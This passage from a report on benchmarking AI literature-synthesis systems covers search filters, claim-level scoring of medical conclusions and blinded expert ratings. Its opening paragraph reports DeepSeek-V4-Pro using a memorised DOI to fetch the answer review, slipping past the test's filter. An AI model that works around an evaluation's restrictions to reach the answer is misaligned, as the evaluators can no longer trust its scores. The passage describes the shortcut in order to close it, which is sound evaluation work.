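DeepSeek-V4-Pro also retrieved a review directly. It had memorised the review's DOI, the permanent identifier of a published article, and used its browsing tool to look this up in Europe PMC, a database of biomedical papers that other programs can query directly. The DOI must have come from the training data, so the model may have seen the review's conclusions there too, and a filter on live search cannot correct for that.

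Jung and colleagues blocked this route and expect to add more rules as agents find new shortcuts. Testers need complete logs to detect these shortcuts. Wang and colleagues also recommend that testers be able to inspect every query, address and page.

Some commercial systems do not allow outside tools, so testers cannot add their own filter. For two systems from Perplexity, Jung and colleagues had to use the company's own search settings, a date limit and a list of up to 20 blocked addresses. They describe this as a best effort and caution that the results may not be perfectly comparable with those of the other systems.

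### How far scores fell

F1 fell for every system in the main comparison when the filter was applied, by 0.020 to 0.172. The best system, o3-deep-research, dropped from 0.508 to 0.337. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had gained 0.091 from unrestricted search and lost 0.085 of that gain with the filter. The smallest fall, for Gemini 3 Pro, could be due to chance because it was below 0.037, the smallest difference between two models that the test could reliably detect.

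The four open-weight models' scores fell by between 0.030 and 0.149. With the filter on, all four scored within 0.022 of their results without search. Either they gained little from reading the underlying studies, or the filter removed some of what they needed.

Jung and colleagues attribute the falls in scores to removing the published answer. This is probably the main cause, but the filter also removes some legitimate evidence, which would lower scores too. Any leaks the filter missed would make the falls look too small. A third run could help separate these effects by removing the same number of equally relevant results that do not reveal the answer. If scores hardly changed in that run, the original falls would mostly be due to leakage.

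### What the filter costs

Blocking every page that mentions Cochrane is too broad a rule. It would block the text of many independent meta-analyses that mention Cochrane only because they used its tool for assessing bias. In the hand-checked sample, three of the 25 blocked pages were harmless. The filter also removes Cochrane reviews on related questions, which a human expert would be free to read.

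It also tries to remove earlier editions of the same review, although some get through because their titles have changed. An expert who updates a review starts from the previous edition, so an AI system without it has a harder job than the expert had. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that using an earlier edition can be realistic. A tester could run the test twice, once with the system starting from nothing and once with it updating the old edition. The most informative questions in the second run would be those where the update changed the conclusion, because on the others a system could score well by copying the old edition.

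The cut-off date has a different problem, because reviewers stop searching months before they publish. One Cochrane review in the benchmark, on cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia in people with cancer, was published at the end of October 2025, but its reviewers searched in April. An AI system could read a trial from July that the reviewers had not seen, and lose marks for using it. Using the date of the reviewers' last search as the cut-off would be fairer.

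Whether to use a clean room depends on what the tester wants to know. If a doctor asks a question that Cochrane has already answered, the best thing an AI system can do is find the review and report it correctly. An unrestricted test measures how well it does this. A clean-room test is a better guide to how the system will perform on questions that nobody has reviewed yet.

### Supplying the studies instead

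A tester can also avoid live search by giving the model the studies that the experts used. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 language models this way. Even the most advanced ones failed to match the experts' conclusion in at least 37% of cases. Failed searches could not be the reason, because the models were given the studies. The researchers found that the models handled uncertain evidence poorly and were not sceptical enough of badly designed studies.

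This method tests only how well a model reads and weighs evidence. A test that requires a search covers the whole job but doesn't show which part went wrong. Using both methods on the same questions gives an estimate of how much worse models do when they have to search. Ha and colleagues did this by having models write the conclusion of a meta-analysis under several conditions. Other models then scored the conclusions from 0 to 5. The table shows the results for the best model, Gemini Flash 2.5.

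| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Title of the meta-analysis only | 2.10 |
| Title, with instructions to reason in steps | 2.90 |
| Abstracts of all the included studies | 3.16 |
| Abstracts that it had to find among 25,000 | 3.17 |
| Abstracts of all the included studies, with their findings reversed | 1.01 |

For this model, having to search made no difference, although several smaller models did worse when they had to. But the search was easy, because 2,250 of the 25,000 abstracts belonged to the 81 meta-analyses and the rest were a random selection from medicine. A real search returns many studies that are almost relevant, such as trials of the right drug in the wrong patients, which are much harder to rule out. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would do when searching the open web.

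The last row is more useful as a test for memorised answers than as evidence of a weakness. If the model had been repeating a conclusion from its training data, reversing the abstracts would have made little difference, but its score fell by two thirds. Ha and colleagues treat the result as a serious weakness because the models accepted false evidence and built conclusions on it, but a human given only those abstracts would also have had little reason to doubt them.

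Supplying abstracts also limits which questions a test can include, because some conclusions depend on details that appear only in the full papers. Ha and colleagues had Gemini Flash 2.5 judge whether each conclusion could be inferred from the abstracts, and kept 187 of 1,463 reviews. This selection probably removed many of the harder cases. It may also have favoured Gemini Flash 2.5 itself, which later got the highest scores.

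### Which questions to include

A score applies only to questions like those in the test. Of the 268 reviews that Jung and colleagues used, 238 (89%) were about the effects of interventions such as drugs, operations or therapies. The remaining 30 were spread across prognosis, qualitative research and other topics, so there were too few of any one kind to show how well AI systems handle it. Nearly every system did worse on the intervention reviews, perhaps because these required combining numerical results from many trials.

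Results may also differ in other fields. Reviews of qualitative research, such as interviews with patients, produce themes rather than effect sizes, and two good teams may group the same interviews differently. In a fast-moving field, a review can be out of date soon after it appears, but Cochrane advises looking for new evidence about every two years. When findings are contested, as in the dispute over rhBMP-2, a single review may represent only one side.

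The benchmark's questions specify the patients and the treatment, but someone with back pain may just ask what to do about it. A tester can add a second version of each question in a patient's words and see whether the answer gets worse.

To cover different kinds of question, the tester can use stratified sampling, dividing the available reviews into groups and drawing the same number from each. It is best to assign the groups before running the AI system, so that its results cannot influence them. One possible scheme follows.

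| Characteristic | Groups | How to assign a review |
|---|---|---|
| Field | For example medicine, education and ecology | By the subject of the review |
| Amount of evidence | 0 to 2, 3 to 10, or more than 10 studies | By the number of studies the reviewers included |
| Controversy | Settled or disputed | By whether independent reviews reach the same conclusion |

This makes 18 groups, so taking 30 questions from each would give a test of 540 questions. Reviews that found no eligible studies are worth including, because the correct answer is that nobody knows, and an AI system may give a fluent answer anyway. Reviews can agree on a question that isn't settled, as the meta-analyses of AI in education showed, so reviews in the "settled" group need the same quality checks as the rest.

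Average scores for small groups of questions are imprecise. In the clean-room test, o3-deep-research's F1 scores had a standard deviation of about 0.19 across questions. The margin of error for a group's average is roughly 1.96 × 0.19 / √n, where n is the number of questions. With 30 questions, it is about 0.07. For the nine cancer reviews in the benchmark sample, it would be about 0.12, which is large compared with the overall average of 0.337.

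An overall score should weight each type of question by how often users ask it. Suppose a system scores 0.40 on settled questions and 0.20 on disputed ones. A test in which 90% of the questions are settled would give it 0.38. If half of users' questions are disputed, a fairer score is 0.30.

### Test sets outside medicine

Few fields have a collection of reviews like Cochrane's, so testers elsewhere have used other kinds of expert writing. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses recent papers from arXiv, where researchers post their work before peer review. The AI system receives information about a paper and must write its related-work section, the part that describes earlier research. Automated measures score the result on synthesis, the quality of the sources it found, and whether readers can verify it. The researchers planned to release new questions every month,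 and their software lets others build a set from papers they choose.

ScholarQABench has about 1,000 literature questions and extends beyond medicine, but new questions are not added regularly. Neither set has a clean room, according to Jung and colleagues, who found none in any of the 12 earlier benchmarks they compared with their own. The lack of one matters a great deal for a test based on related-work sections, because the experts' version is online in the original paper.

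A related-work section is also a weaker reference standard than a systematic review. Researchers write it to show what is new about their own paper and choose which studies to mention without a protocol, so two researchers could introduce the same result by citing largely different work. An AI system may therefore score low only because it made a different reasonable selection, and a high score does not show that it judged the strength of the evidence correctly.

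In fields without sound reviews, specialists can write new answers instead. Wang and colleagues recommend private test sets to guard against leaks, but sending the questions to a commercial AI system gives its developer a copy. Before sending them, the tester should make sure that the developer will not train on them.

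## Scoring agreement claim by claim

For each question, the tester compares the AI system's paragraph with the experts'. The two may agree about a treatment's benefit, differ about its harms, and each mention things the other omits. A single grade for the whole paragraph would hide this, so Jung and colleagues split both paragraphs into claims and compare those.

### From a paragraph to a list of claims

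SciConBench uses language models to split text into claims. An AI synthesis about the herbal tablet might contain the sentence "It may add a few minutes of sleep, but it often causes drowsiness."

1. Software divides the paragraph into sentences and discards greetings and other filler.
2. A model splits each sentence into claims, here "It may add a few minutes of sleep" and "It often causes drowsiness."
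3. The model replaces vague words such as "it" with whatever they refer to.
4. A smaller model looks for missing comparisons and conditions and adds them from the paragraph. The first claim becomes "The herbal tablet may add a few minutes of sleep in adults with insomnia, compared with a placebo."
5. The smaller model removes claims that neither help to answer the question nor give useful background.
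6. It removes claims that repeat another claim from the same sentence.

In step 5, the model sorts claims into "Foo" and "Not Foo" using the prompt's definition of "Foo". The word "relevant" might lead it to apply a different meaning of relevance instead.

Step 5 is not applied to the experts' conclusions, because the experts wrote them to answer the question. Because of a gap in step 6, a claim that appears in both the first and last sentences of a synthesis counts twice, which raises precision if the claim is right and lowers it if it is wrong.

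Two doctors checked 469 claims drawn from 200 sentences. They judged 96.4% of the claims to be faithful to the original sentence and 96.0% to be complete. Repetition was a more common problem, affecting 13% of the AI-written sentences and 6% of the experts'.

Jung and colleagues describe two typical mistakes. In one, an AI synthesis said that "some studies" found less chemotherapy toxicity with melatonin, and the splitting model turned this into a broader association. In the other, the synthesis warned of a possible lymphoma risk from certain arthritis drugs in children (hazard ratio 2.64, confidence interval 0.93 to 7.51). The extracted claim kept the warning but omitted the numbers, so a reader couldn't tell how large or uncertain the risk was.

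### Labelling the claims

To measure precision, a judge compares each claim in the AI synthesis with the review and gives it one of three labels.

- Supported: the review states the claim or clearly implies it, with the same scope and certainty.
- Contradicted: the claim conflicts with the review, or it overstates or overgeneralises what the reviewers found.
- Not supported: the review doesn't address the claim, or is too ambiguous to settle it.

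The second label covers claims that overstate the experts' conclusion as well as claims that oppose it. If the experts concluded that the tablet may add a few minutes of sleep, "the tablet shortens sleep" and "the tablet works for everyone" would both count as contradicted. This makes splitting mistakes more important, because a splitting model that drops a cautious phrase such as "some studies" can create a contradiction that the AI system never wrote. In AI-written text, 3.4% of extracted claims were unfaithful, or about one in a synthesis of 30 claims.

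To measure recall, the judge labels each claim in the experts' conclusion as either supported or not supported by the AI synthesis.

Doctors needed about six minutes to label each claim. One system, o3-deep-research, made 8,006 claims in its 268 clean-room answers, so labelling them all by hand would take about 800 hours. SciConBench therefore uses another language model as an automated judge, whose reliability has to be assessed separately. For precision, the judge receives only the review's abstract and plain-language summary, whereas the doctors who labelled the validation claims could read the full article. The judge may therefore label a correct claim as not supported if the relevant detail appears only in the full article.

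### Precision, recall and F1

The scores follow from counting the labels:

precision = (supported claims / all claims) × (1 − contradicted claims / all claims)

recall = reference claims covered / all reference claims

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The second factor in the precision formula penalizes contradictions. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A synthesis with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5.

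Suppose a synthesis makes 20 claims, and the review supports 10, contradicts 2 and neither supports nor contradicts the other 8. Precision is 10/20 × (1 − 2/20), or 0.45. If the synthesis covers 4 of the 8 claims in the experts' conclusion, recall is 4/8, or 0.50. F1 is then 2 × 0.45 × 0.50 / 0.95, or 0.474.

If the judge had labelled the two contradicted claims as not supported, precision and F1 would both be 0.50. The contradiction labels therefore lower F1 by only 0.026. Even if every answer contained two such claims, the difference would be smaller than 0.037, the minimum reliably detectable with the test's 268 questions.

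A system that reverses a treatment effect also loses a supported claim and some recall, but so does a system that omits the effect. The next table starts from the version without contradictions and changes only the claim about whether the treatment works.

| What the synthesis does with the main effect | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States it correctly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Leaves it out | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
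| Reverses it | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

A patient would be much worse off with the third synthesis than with the second, yet their scores differ by only 0.02. One such reversal among 268 questions would lower a system's average F1 by less than 0.0004, so the error barely shows up in the average. A tester who cares about reversed effects has to count them separately, and may also want to weight errors by severity.

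### How AI systems have scored

In the first round of clean-room tests, in which a filter blocked the published answers, o3-deep-research had the best F1, 0.337. Its precision averaged 0.441 and its recall 0.342. F1 can be lower than both averages because Jung and colleagues calculate it for each question before averaging, and a system may have high precision on one question and high recall on another.

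Searching the web didn't always help. GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 from memory alone, about the same as the best research agent, and 0.300 when it could search with the filter on. It may have learned a lot from earlier editions of the reviews and from the underlying trials.

The share of conclusions with at least one contradicted claim ranged from 44.8% to 84.0% across runs with and without the filter, and from 44.8% to 80.6% with the filter on. The table gives clean-room results for six of the eight systems.

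| System | F1 | Claims per conclusion | Claims contradicted | Conclusions with a contradicted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 0.337 | 30 | 6.3% | 73.1% |
| o4-mini-deep-research | 0.315 | 26 | 6.9% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.300 | 53 | 4.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.297 | 35 | 4.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.194 | 20 | 6.3% | 61.2% |
| DR Tulu | 0.145 | 16 | 5.3% | 44.8% |

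The last column is a poor way to rank the systems because it depends heavily on the length of their conclusions. DR Tulu, an open-source research agent, had a higher rate of contradicted claims than GPT-5.1, but it made fewer claims, so it had the smallest share of conclusions with a contradiction. At these rates, randomly scattered contradictions would appear in about 58% of DR Tulu's conclusions and 91% of GPT-5.1's. The real figures are lower because contradictions tend to cluster in the same conclusions. A tester should report the rate per claim as well as the rate per conclusion.

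Longer conclusions generally covered more of the experts' points (higher recall), but a larger share of their claims were not supported by the review (lower precision). F1 did not consistently improve with length.

Jung and colleagues found three common types of failure. Systems reversed the effect of a treatment, misjudged the quality of the evidence, or drew a broad conclusion where the experts had given separate results for each outcome. The researchers also read 20 logs of agents at work. In 18, the agent made errors while combining the evidence. Some agents reported "very uncertain" findings with too much confidence, and some gave effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources they had retrieved. Only 6 logs showed problems with finding or choosing sources. Better search alone would therefore not fix most of these failures, though 20 logs are too few to give precise rates.

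Newer models do somewhat better. In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested seven recent models on 185 reviews published since July 2025, again with the filter on. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest F1 (0.411), with a precision of 0.440 and a recall of 0.450. The other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall (0.481) but the lowest precision (0.264).

These scores come from a different set of questions, so comparing 0.411 with the earlier 0.337 requires some caution. Kimi K3 scored 0.308 on 100 of the earlier questions and 0.323 on the newer set, which suggests that the two sets are about equally hard and that most of GPT-6.1 Sol's lead is real progress. SciConBench's live dashboard adds new models each month and also ranks them by the share of their conclusions that contain a contradicted claim.

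### Products that people already use

Jung and colleagues put the same 268 questions to three products that doctors and the public already use. Google AI Overview is the summary that appears with Google's search results, Google AI Mode answers questions in a conversation, and OpenEvidence is an assistant for clinicians. The researchers could not apply their filter to these products, so the products still had access to the Cochrane reviews.

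| Product | Precision | Recall | F1 | Conclusions with a contradicted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 50.8% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 | 59.0% |

OpenEvidence did about as well as o3-deep-research without the filter (0.508), but it left out nearly half of the experts' claims. About 3% of its claims were contradicted, compared with 5.5% for AI Overview and 6.2% for AI Mode.

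Jung argues in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that the answer was already online, so the products probably failed at synthesis, for example in judging the quality of evidence. This is plausible, but a product may instead have failed to open the review. Only a log of the pages it read could settle this.

Overstatements count as contradictions, and some will be too minor to affect treatment, so the figures don't show that half of OpenEvidence's answers would mislead a doctor. A tester would need specialists to read the contradicted claims and decide which ones matter.

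### True claims that the review doesn't mention

The main objection to this kind of scoring is that it penalises a system for being right about something the reviewers didn't discuss. A synthesis about the herbal tablet might correctly add that the tablet interacts with a common blood thinner. If the review covered only sleep, that claim would count as unsupported and reduce the system's precision.

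In o3-deep-research's clean-room answers, the review supported 45.0% of claims, contradicted 6.3% and did not support the other 48.7%. Nobody has checked how many of the unsupported claims are true. With all claims pooled, precision is 0.450 × 0.937, or 0.42. If every unsupported claim were true and counted as supported, it would be 0.937 × 0.937, or 0.88.

F1 would rise much less, from 0.36 to 0.46, because the answers covered only 31.5% of the experts' claims. (The 0.36 differs from the published 0.337 because it pools claims across all questions.) The objection is a good reason not to read low precision as a high error rate, but it can't explain most of the gap between this system and a perfect score.

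There are also reasons to count unsupported claims against a synthesis. Readers have to check these claims before relying on them, and developers could otherwise raise the score by padding answers with true but trivial statements. Publishing the shares of supported, contradicted and unsupported claims alongside F1 is more informative than publishing F1 alone. Specialists can then check a random sample of the unsupported claims against the original studies. If 60 of 100 sampled claims were true, the share of all unsupported claims that are true would probably be between 50% and 70%.

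Recall has the opposite problem. It treats everything in the experts' conclusion as necessary, but another expert might consider some of it unimportant. To see what score a good synthesis could achieve, Jung and colleagues scored the experts' own conclusions from 100 of the reviews as if an AI system had written them. The average F1 was 0.95.

Splitting and labelling therefore lose few points when the two texts are identical, but Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this test does not establish what score human experts would get. A second team would choose different details and wording, and would sometimes reach a different conclusion, as the York and Oregon teams did on rhBMP-2. The automated judge also sometimes fails to match equivalent medical terms, and comparing a text with itself barely tests for this.

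A real human score would require independent experts to answer the same questions, and a Cochrane review can take more than two years. A faster option is to find questions that two teams have reviewed separately and score one team's published conclusion against the other's. If experts scored only 0.6 against each other, a system with an F1 of 0.41 would look much closer to expert performance than it does next to 0.95.

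### Scoring the direction of an effect

Another approach is to ask a narrow question with a fixed set of answers. MedEvidence, the test set introduced in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, does this and gives models the studies the experts used. The version presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026 covers 25 models and 284 questions, which come from 100 Cochrane reviews and are based on 329 articles.

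The researchers built each question by hand.

1. They chose reviews published between January 2014 and April 2024 for which every included study had at least an abstract in PubMed, a database of medical papers.
2. An annotator picked a statement from the review's main results that compared a treatment with a control. They turned it into a question of the form "Is the risk of cholera higher, lower, or the same when comparing the vaccine to placebo?"
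3. The annotator recorded the experts' answer as higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. If the reviewers had graded the certainty of the evidence, the annotator recorded that too.
4. They collected the studies behind the statement and kept the question only if studies with usable numbers made up at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis.

The model reads the studies, explains its reasoning and chooses one of the five answers. Software marks the choice right or wrong. If the model reverses the direction of an effect, it gets the whole question wrong, whereas in a long synthesis the same error would be one wrong claim among dozens.

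DeepSeek V3 was the most accurate model at 62.4% (95% confidence interval 56% to 68%), followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. Clinicians who answered under a time limit did better than any model, but even the best of them scored below 75%. An expert in a hurry would therefore also have missed some of the questions the models got wrong. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

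Extra reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy, and training on medical texts mostly reduced it. Larger models did better up to about 70 billion parameters, after which the gains were small. Accuracy tended to fall as the supplied studies got longer.

### Weak and conflicting evidence

Models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They rarely chose that answer and often chose "no difference" instead. "No difference" is a finding that two treatments work about equally well, while "uncertain effect" means the studies can't show whether they do.

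In one example, the question was whether early HIV treatment, compared with delayed treatment, raised the risk of an inflammatory complication in people with a fungal infection. Of two trials, one found a significantly higher risk and the other found no significant difference. A model answered "higher". The experts answered that the effect was uncertain, because there were few cases, the confidence intervals were wide, and the people making the partly subjective diagnosis knew which treatment each patient had received.

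Accuracy rose steadily with the certainty the reviewers assigned to the evidence. This is probably partly because "uncertain effect" is usually the right answer when the evidence is poor, and models avoid that answer. The researchers also tried a prompt that told models to summarise each study's design and population and grade its evidence. Models still did worse on weak evidence, so a lack of instructions to consider study quality doesn't fully explain the pattern.

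Conflicting studies also made the questions harder. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92.45% of questions when every study, taken alone, supported the experts' answer, and on 41.21% when none did. Questions in the second group can still be answerable because pooling can reveal an effect that no single trial can establish.

The researchers give the example of three trials of resuscitation by untrained bystanders. None of the trials found a significant difference in survival between continuous chest compressions and compressions with pauses for rescue breaths. The pooled results showed better survival with continuous compressions, with a risk ratio of 1.21 and a confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.46. If the three trials had been equally large and had each found the same ratio, each one's interval would have run from about 0.88 to 1.67, which includes 1, or no effect. A model given the three separate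 results produced the answer "no difference" because it counted how many trials found a significant difference instead of combining their numbers.

The gap between 92% and 41% probably exaggerates the effect of conflict, because the researchers used DeepSeek V3 to decide what each study showed. If a question has only one study, "full agreement" means that DeepSeek V3 gave the right answer when it read that study, so it is unlikely to get the same question wrong in the main test. Having people classify the studies would remove this circularity.

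### Scoring the size of an effect

A synthesis can get the direction of an effect right but be far off on its size. In a Cochrane review of cholera vaccines, two doses of one vaccine cut cases by 76% over two years, but the review's conclusion is only that the vaccine reduces cases. A synthesis that put the reduction at 20% would be correct under MedEvidence's rules and would cover the conclusion's claim in SciConBench. SciConBench's judge might catch the wrong number when measuring precision, since the abstract contains the 76%, but the error would count against only one claim.

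To test effect sizes properly, the tester needs to extract the estimate and its confidence interval from both texts, along with the outcome, comparison and follow-up time, which must match for two estimates to be comparable. The tester then has to decide how large a difference between the estimates to accept. In the experiment by Tendal and colleagues, experts working from the same trial reports agreed to within 0.1 standard deviations on only 31% of pooled results, so a system held to that tolerance would fail many questions on which experts also differ.

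One solution is to ask whether the difference would change a decision. Suppose patients need at least 15 extra minutes of sleep to notice a benefit, and the experts estimate that the herbal tablet adds 3 minutes. An AI estimate of 8 minutes is more than twice as large, but the benefit would still be too small to notice. An estimate of 20 minutes would change that judgement. The tester should also compare the confidence intervals, because an estimate of 8 minutes with an interval extending to 25 minutes leaves a noticeable benefit possible.

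For risks, the starting level matters too. Suppose the experts estimate that a drug multiplies the risk of a stroke by 0.8 and the AI system estimates 0.5. Among people with a risk of 10 in 1,000, the drug would prevent 2 strokes per 1,000 people by the experts' estimate and 5 by the system's. Among people with a risk of 200 in 1,000, the figures would be 40 and 100. The same error in the ratio produces a twenty times larger error in the number of strokes prevented in the second group.

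### Scoring stated certainty

Certainty needs its own score because the other measures don't always account for it. MedEvidence counts "X may reduce Y" and "X reduces Y" as the same answer. It also leaves out results where the experts reported a difference but were very uncertain about it, which is where overconfidence would be easiest to detect. SciConBench requires a supported claim to match the review's certainty, but it doesn't separate mismatches in certainty from other errors.

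If the experts used GRADE, the tester can compare certainty for each outcome. The tester first translates the wording of the AI synthesis into one of GRADE's four levels, using rules fixed in advance. Cochrane reviews usually use "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low certainty. A plain statement such as "the tablet improves sleep" reads as high certainty, so it makes sense to score it that way even if the AI system never mentioned certainty.

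A validation should count overstatements and understatements separately. Two systems could each match the experts' certainty ratings on 70 of 100 outcomes, but one might overstate certainty on 28 and understate it on 2, while the other does each on 15. Readers of the first system's syntheses would more often trust weak evidence. The size of the mismatch also matters, because presenting very low certainty as high is worse than presenting moderate certainty as high.

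The Cochrane review of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia in people with cancer shows how the three scores can differ. It found that, compared with an inactive control, the therapy "may slightly reduce" insomnia severity, by 5.86 points on a 28-point scale. An AI synthesis could report this result in several ways.

| Sentence in the AI synthesis | Direction | Size | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
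| The therapy may slightly reduce insomnia severity. | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| The therapy reduces insomnia severity by 5.86 points. | Matches | Matches | Overstated |
| The therapy may greatly reduce insomnia severity. | Matches | Overstated | Matches |
| The therapy may slightly increase insomnia severity. | Reversed | Wrong | Matches |

A test of direction alone would mark the first three sentences as equally correct.

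## Blind expert ratings and automated judges

To assess whether a synthesis is well organised and useful to specialists, testers can ask experts to compare AI-written and human-written texts without knowing which is which. A count of supported claims does not measure these qualities. Expert ratings take a lot of experts' time, so many developers now use a language model as the judge instead.

### Setting up a blinded comparison

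Raters need to know a topic well enough to notice what a text leaves out. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 105 people who had written AI papers. Each listed their research areas, their publications and at least five papers they knew well, and then received comparisons within those areas. In a small specialty, the raters may also have to write the human texts. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) had ten specialists each summarise the literature on one question and then rate summaries on five others. This kept them from grading their own work, but a rater might still recognise a colleague's style.

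The texts need the same blinding as in adjudication, with no names, a random order and uniform formatting. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, compared three AI syntheses about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. They put all the citations in one format and left the claims and cautious wording unchanged. Some clues to their source remained, since one synthesis was about twice as long as the others and another used more lists. Having a language model rewrite the texts would hide such clues but could also change the content. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools altered the meaning of texts when asked only to correct the grammar. It is safer to give every writer, human or AI, the same instructions on structure.

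Those instructions should include a word limit, because a longer text can cover more and may look more thorough. The headache specialists had to write 200 to 300 words. Shortening the AI text afterwards is a weaker solution, because raters then judge a text that users would never see.

Raters should also score separate criteria, so that the tester can see why they preferred one text. Zhao and colleagues asked raters which draft had better coverage of the literature, support for its claims, structure, suggestions for future research, and overall usefulness. For each criterion, raters could choose either draft, a tie or "both bad". The last option matters because a draft can be better than the alternative and still be unusable. Raters also had to explain their choices, and the instructions warned them not to mistake fluent prose or a long reference list for quality. In the headache study, raters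 started from ten points and deducted one for each flaw they identified.

At least two people should rate each text, because raters differ in how generous they are. Two storm experts gave the Spanish-plume syntheses a total of 300 ratings, scoring each of ten themes from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The table shows their averages.

| Tool that wrote the synthesis | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
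| NotebookLM | 3.68 | 2.78 |
| Codex | 3.34 | 2.92 |
| Claude Code | 4.32 | 2.82 |

Reviewer A's scores averaged almost a point higher than Reviewer B's. If A had rated only NotebookLM's synthesis and B only Claude Code's, NotebookLM would have won by 3.68 to 2.82, even though both reviewers scored Claude Code higher. Every rater should therefore score every text or, if that takes too long, every text on a given question.

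The two reviewers also ranked the tools differently, with A putting Claude Code first and B putting Codex first. But B's three averages were within 0.14 points of each other, so B's order could easily be due to chance. The more important disagreement is that A saw a large difference in quality among the tools, while B saw almost none.

### Opposite results in two large comparisons

Asai, He and colleagues (2024) found that experts often preferred AI answers to human ones. Their system, OpenScholar, retrieves passages from 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer, generates feedback on the draft and revises it. They tested it on ScholarQABench, which they say has 2,967 questions (Jung and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks put it at about 1,000). For 108 of these questions, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote full answers without AI help, taking 56 minutes on average.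 Sixteen experts, including the 12 who had written the answers, then compared AI and human answers to questions they had not answered themselves.

| System | AI answer preferred | Tie | Human answer preferred | AI share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 37% |
| OpenScholar with a small model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 58% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 75% |

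The paper appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026) reports similar headline figures and the researchers' warning that such systems cannot fully automate synthesis. The models date from 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

Zhao and colleagues found the opposite with newer models. They took topics from survey papers with more than 50 citations and asked nine AI systems to write a literature review on each. Of about 3,000 expert judgements, 904 compared an AI draft with a human draft and had a clear winner on overall usefulness. The AI draft won 208 of these (23.0%). This rate covers all the AI systems together, although the paper's abstract attributes it to the strongest ones.

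Zhao and colleagues also converted the results into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

Here the gap is the opponent's rating minus one's own. The next table applies this formula to GPT-5.2, the AI system with the highest overall rating. The last column shows how often two experts agreed when they judged the same comparison.

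| Criterion | Human drafts | GPT-5.2 | Expected GPT-5.2 wins | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 1,787 | 1,633 | 29% | 83% |
| Support for claims | 1,566 | 1,537 | 46% | 56% |
| Structure | 1,503 | 1,322 | 26% | 64% |
| Research suggestions | 1,522 | 1,273 | 19% | 56% |
| Overall usefulness | 1,669 | 1,449 | 22% | 86% |

GPT-5.2 comes close to the human drafts only on support for claims, and this result is doubtful because experts agreed on that criterion little more than half the time. Inconsistent ratings push any win rate towards 50%. Raters have to open the cited papers to judge support properly, and two raters who check different citations can reasonably disagree.

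The overall figures are also slightly inconsistent. If the best system wins 22% of its matches against human drafts, all nine systems together should win a smaller share, but they won 23%. Perhaps the strongest systems played most of these matches, or the ratings exaggerate the gap.

### Why the results differ

The task probably explains part of the difference. OpenScholar answered specific questions, where finding more relevant material is a clear advantage, and when raters gave reasons for their choice, they mentioned coverage most often. A literature review also has to organise a whole field and identify what research it still needs, and AI drafts lost most heavily in those areas. Progress in AI cannot explain the difference, since the newer models did worse.

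The human texts also differed. Raters compared OpenScholar's answers with ones that each took one person about an hour to write. Zhao and colleagues call their human drafts expert-written but do not state who wrote them or how long they took. If these drafts came from the published surveys that supplied the topics, they could have taken several people months of work.

OpenScholar's answers were 2.0 times as long as the human ones with the small model and 2.4 times as long with GPT-4o. To test whether length influenced the ratings, Asai and colleagues took the longer answers to 50 of the questions and had GPT-4o shorten them to about 333 words, close to the human average. Experts preferred the shortened answer or called it a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length answers. Length therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the result, although some wins could have become ties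 without changing the combined figure.

Whether raters have the chance to check facts may matter more. OpenScholar's raters spent about five minutes on each comparison, and Asai and colleagues acknowledge that they may have judged the writing more than the facts. The results for GPT-4o without search suggest that they did. On these 108 questions, its citations scored 0.7 out of 100 for accuracy, largely because it cited papers that do not exist. Yet raters called 70% of its answers useful and preferred nearly a third of them to an expert's. Asai and colleagues also don't say, in their main description of the experiment, whether raters knew which answer came from a person. Zhao and colleagues hid this from raters and let them look up the citations.

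Zhao and colleagues included several general-purpose models without research tools, which lowered the AI average. In a smaller test, they added Open Deep Research, which they class with systems built for literature reviews. Its overall rating was only 80 points below the human drafts' rating, which implies that it would beat a human draft about 39% of the time.

Nobody has measured how much each of these factors contributes. A tester could measure this by having the same raters compare an AI text with a one-hour answer and with a condensed published review, all on the same topic and of the same length.

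### Whether the raters can tell who wrote the text

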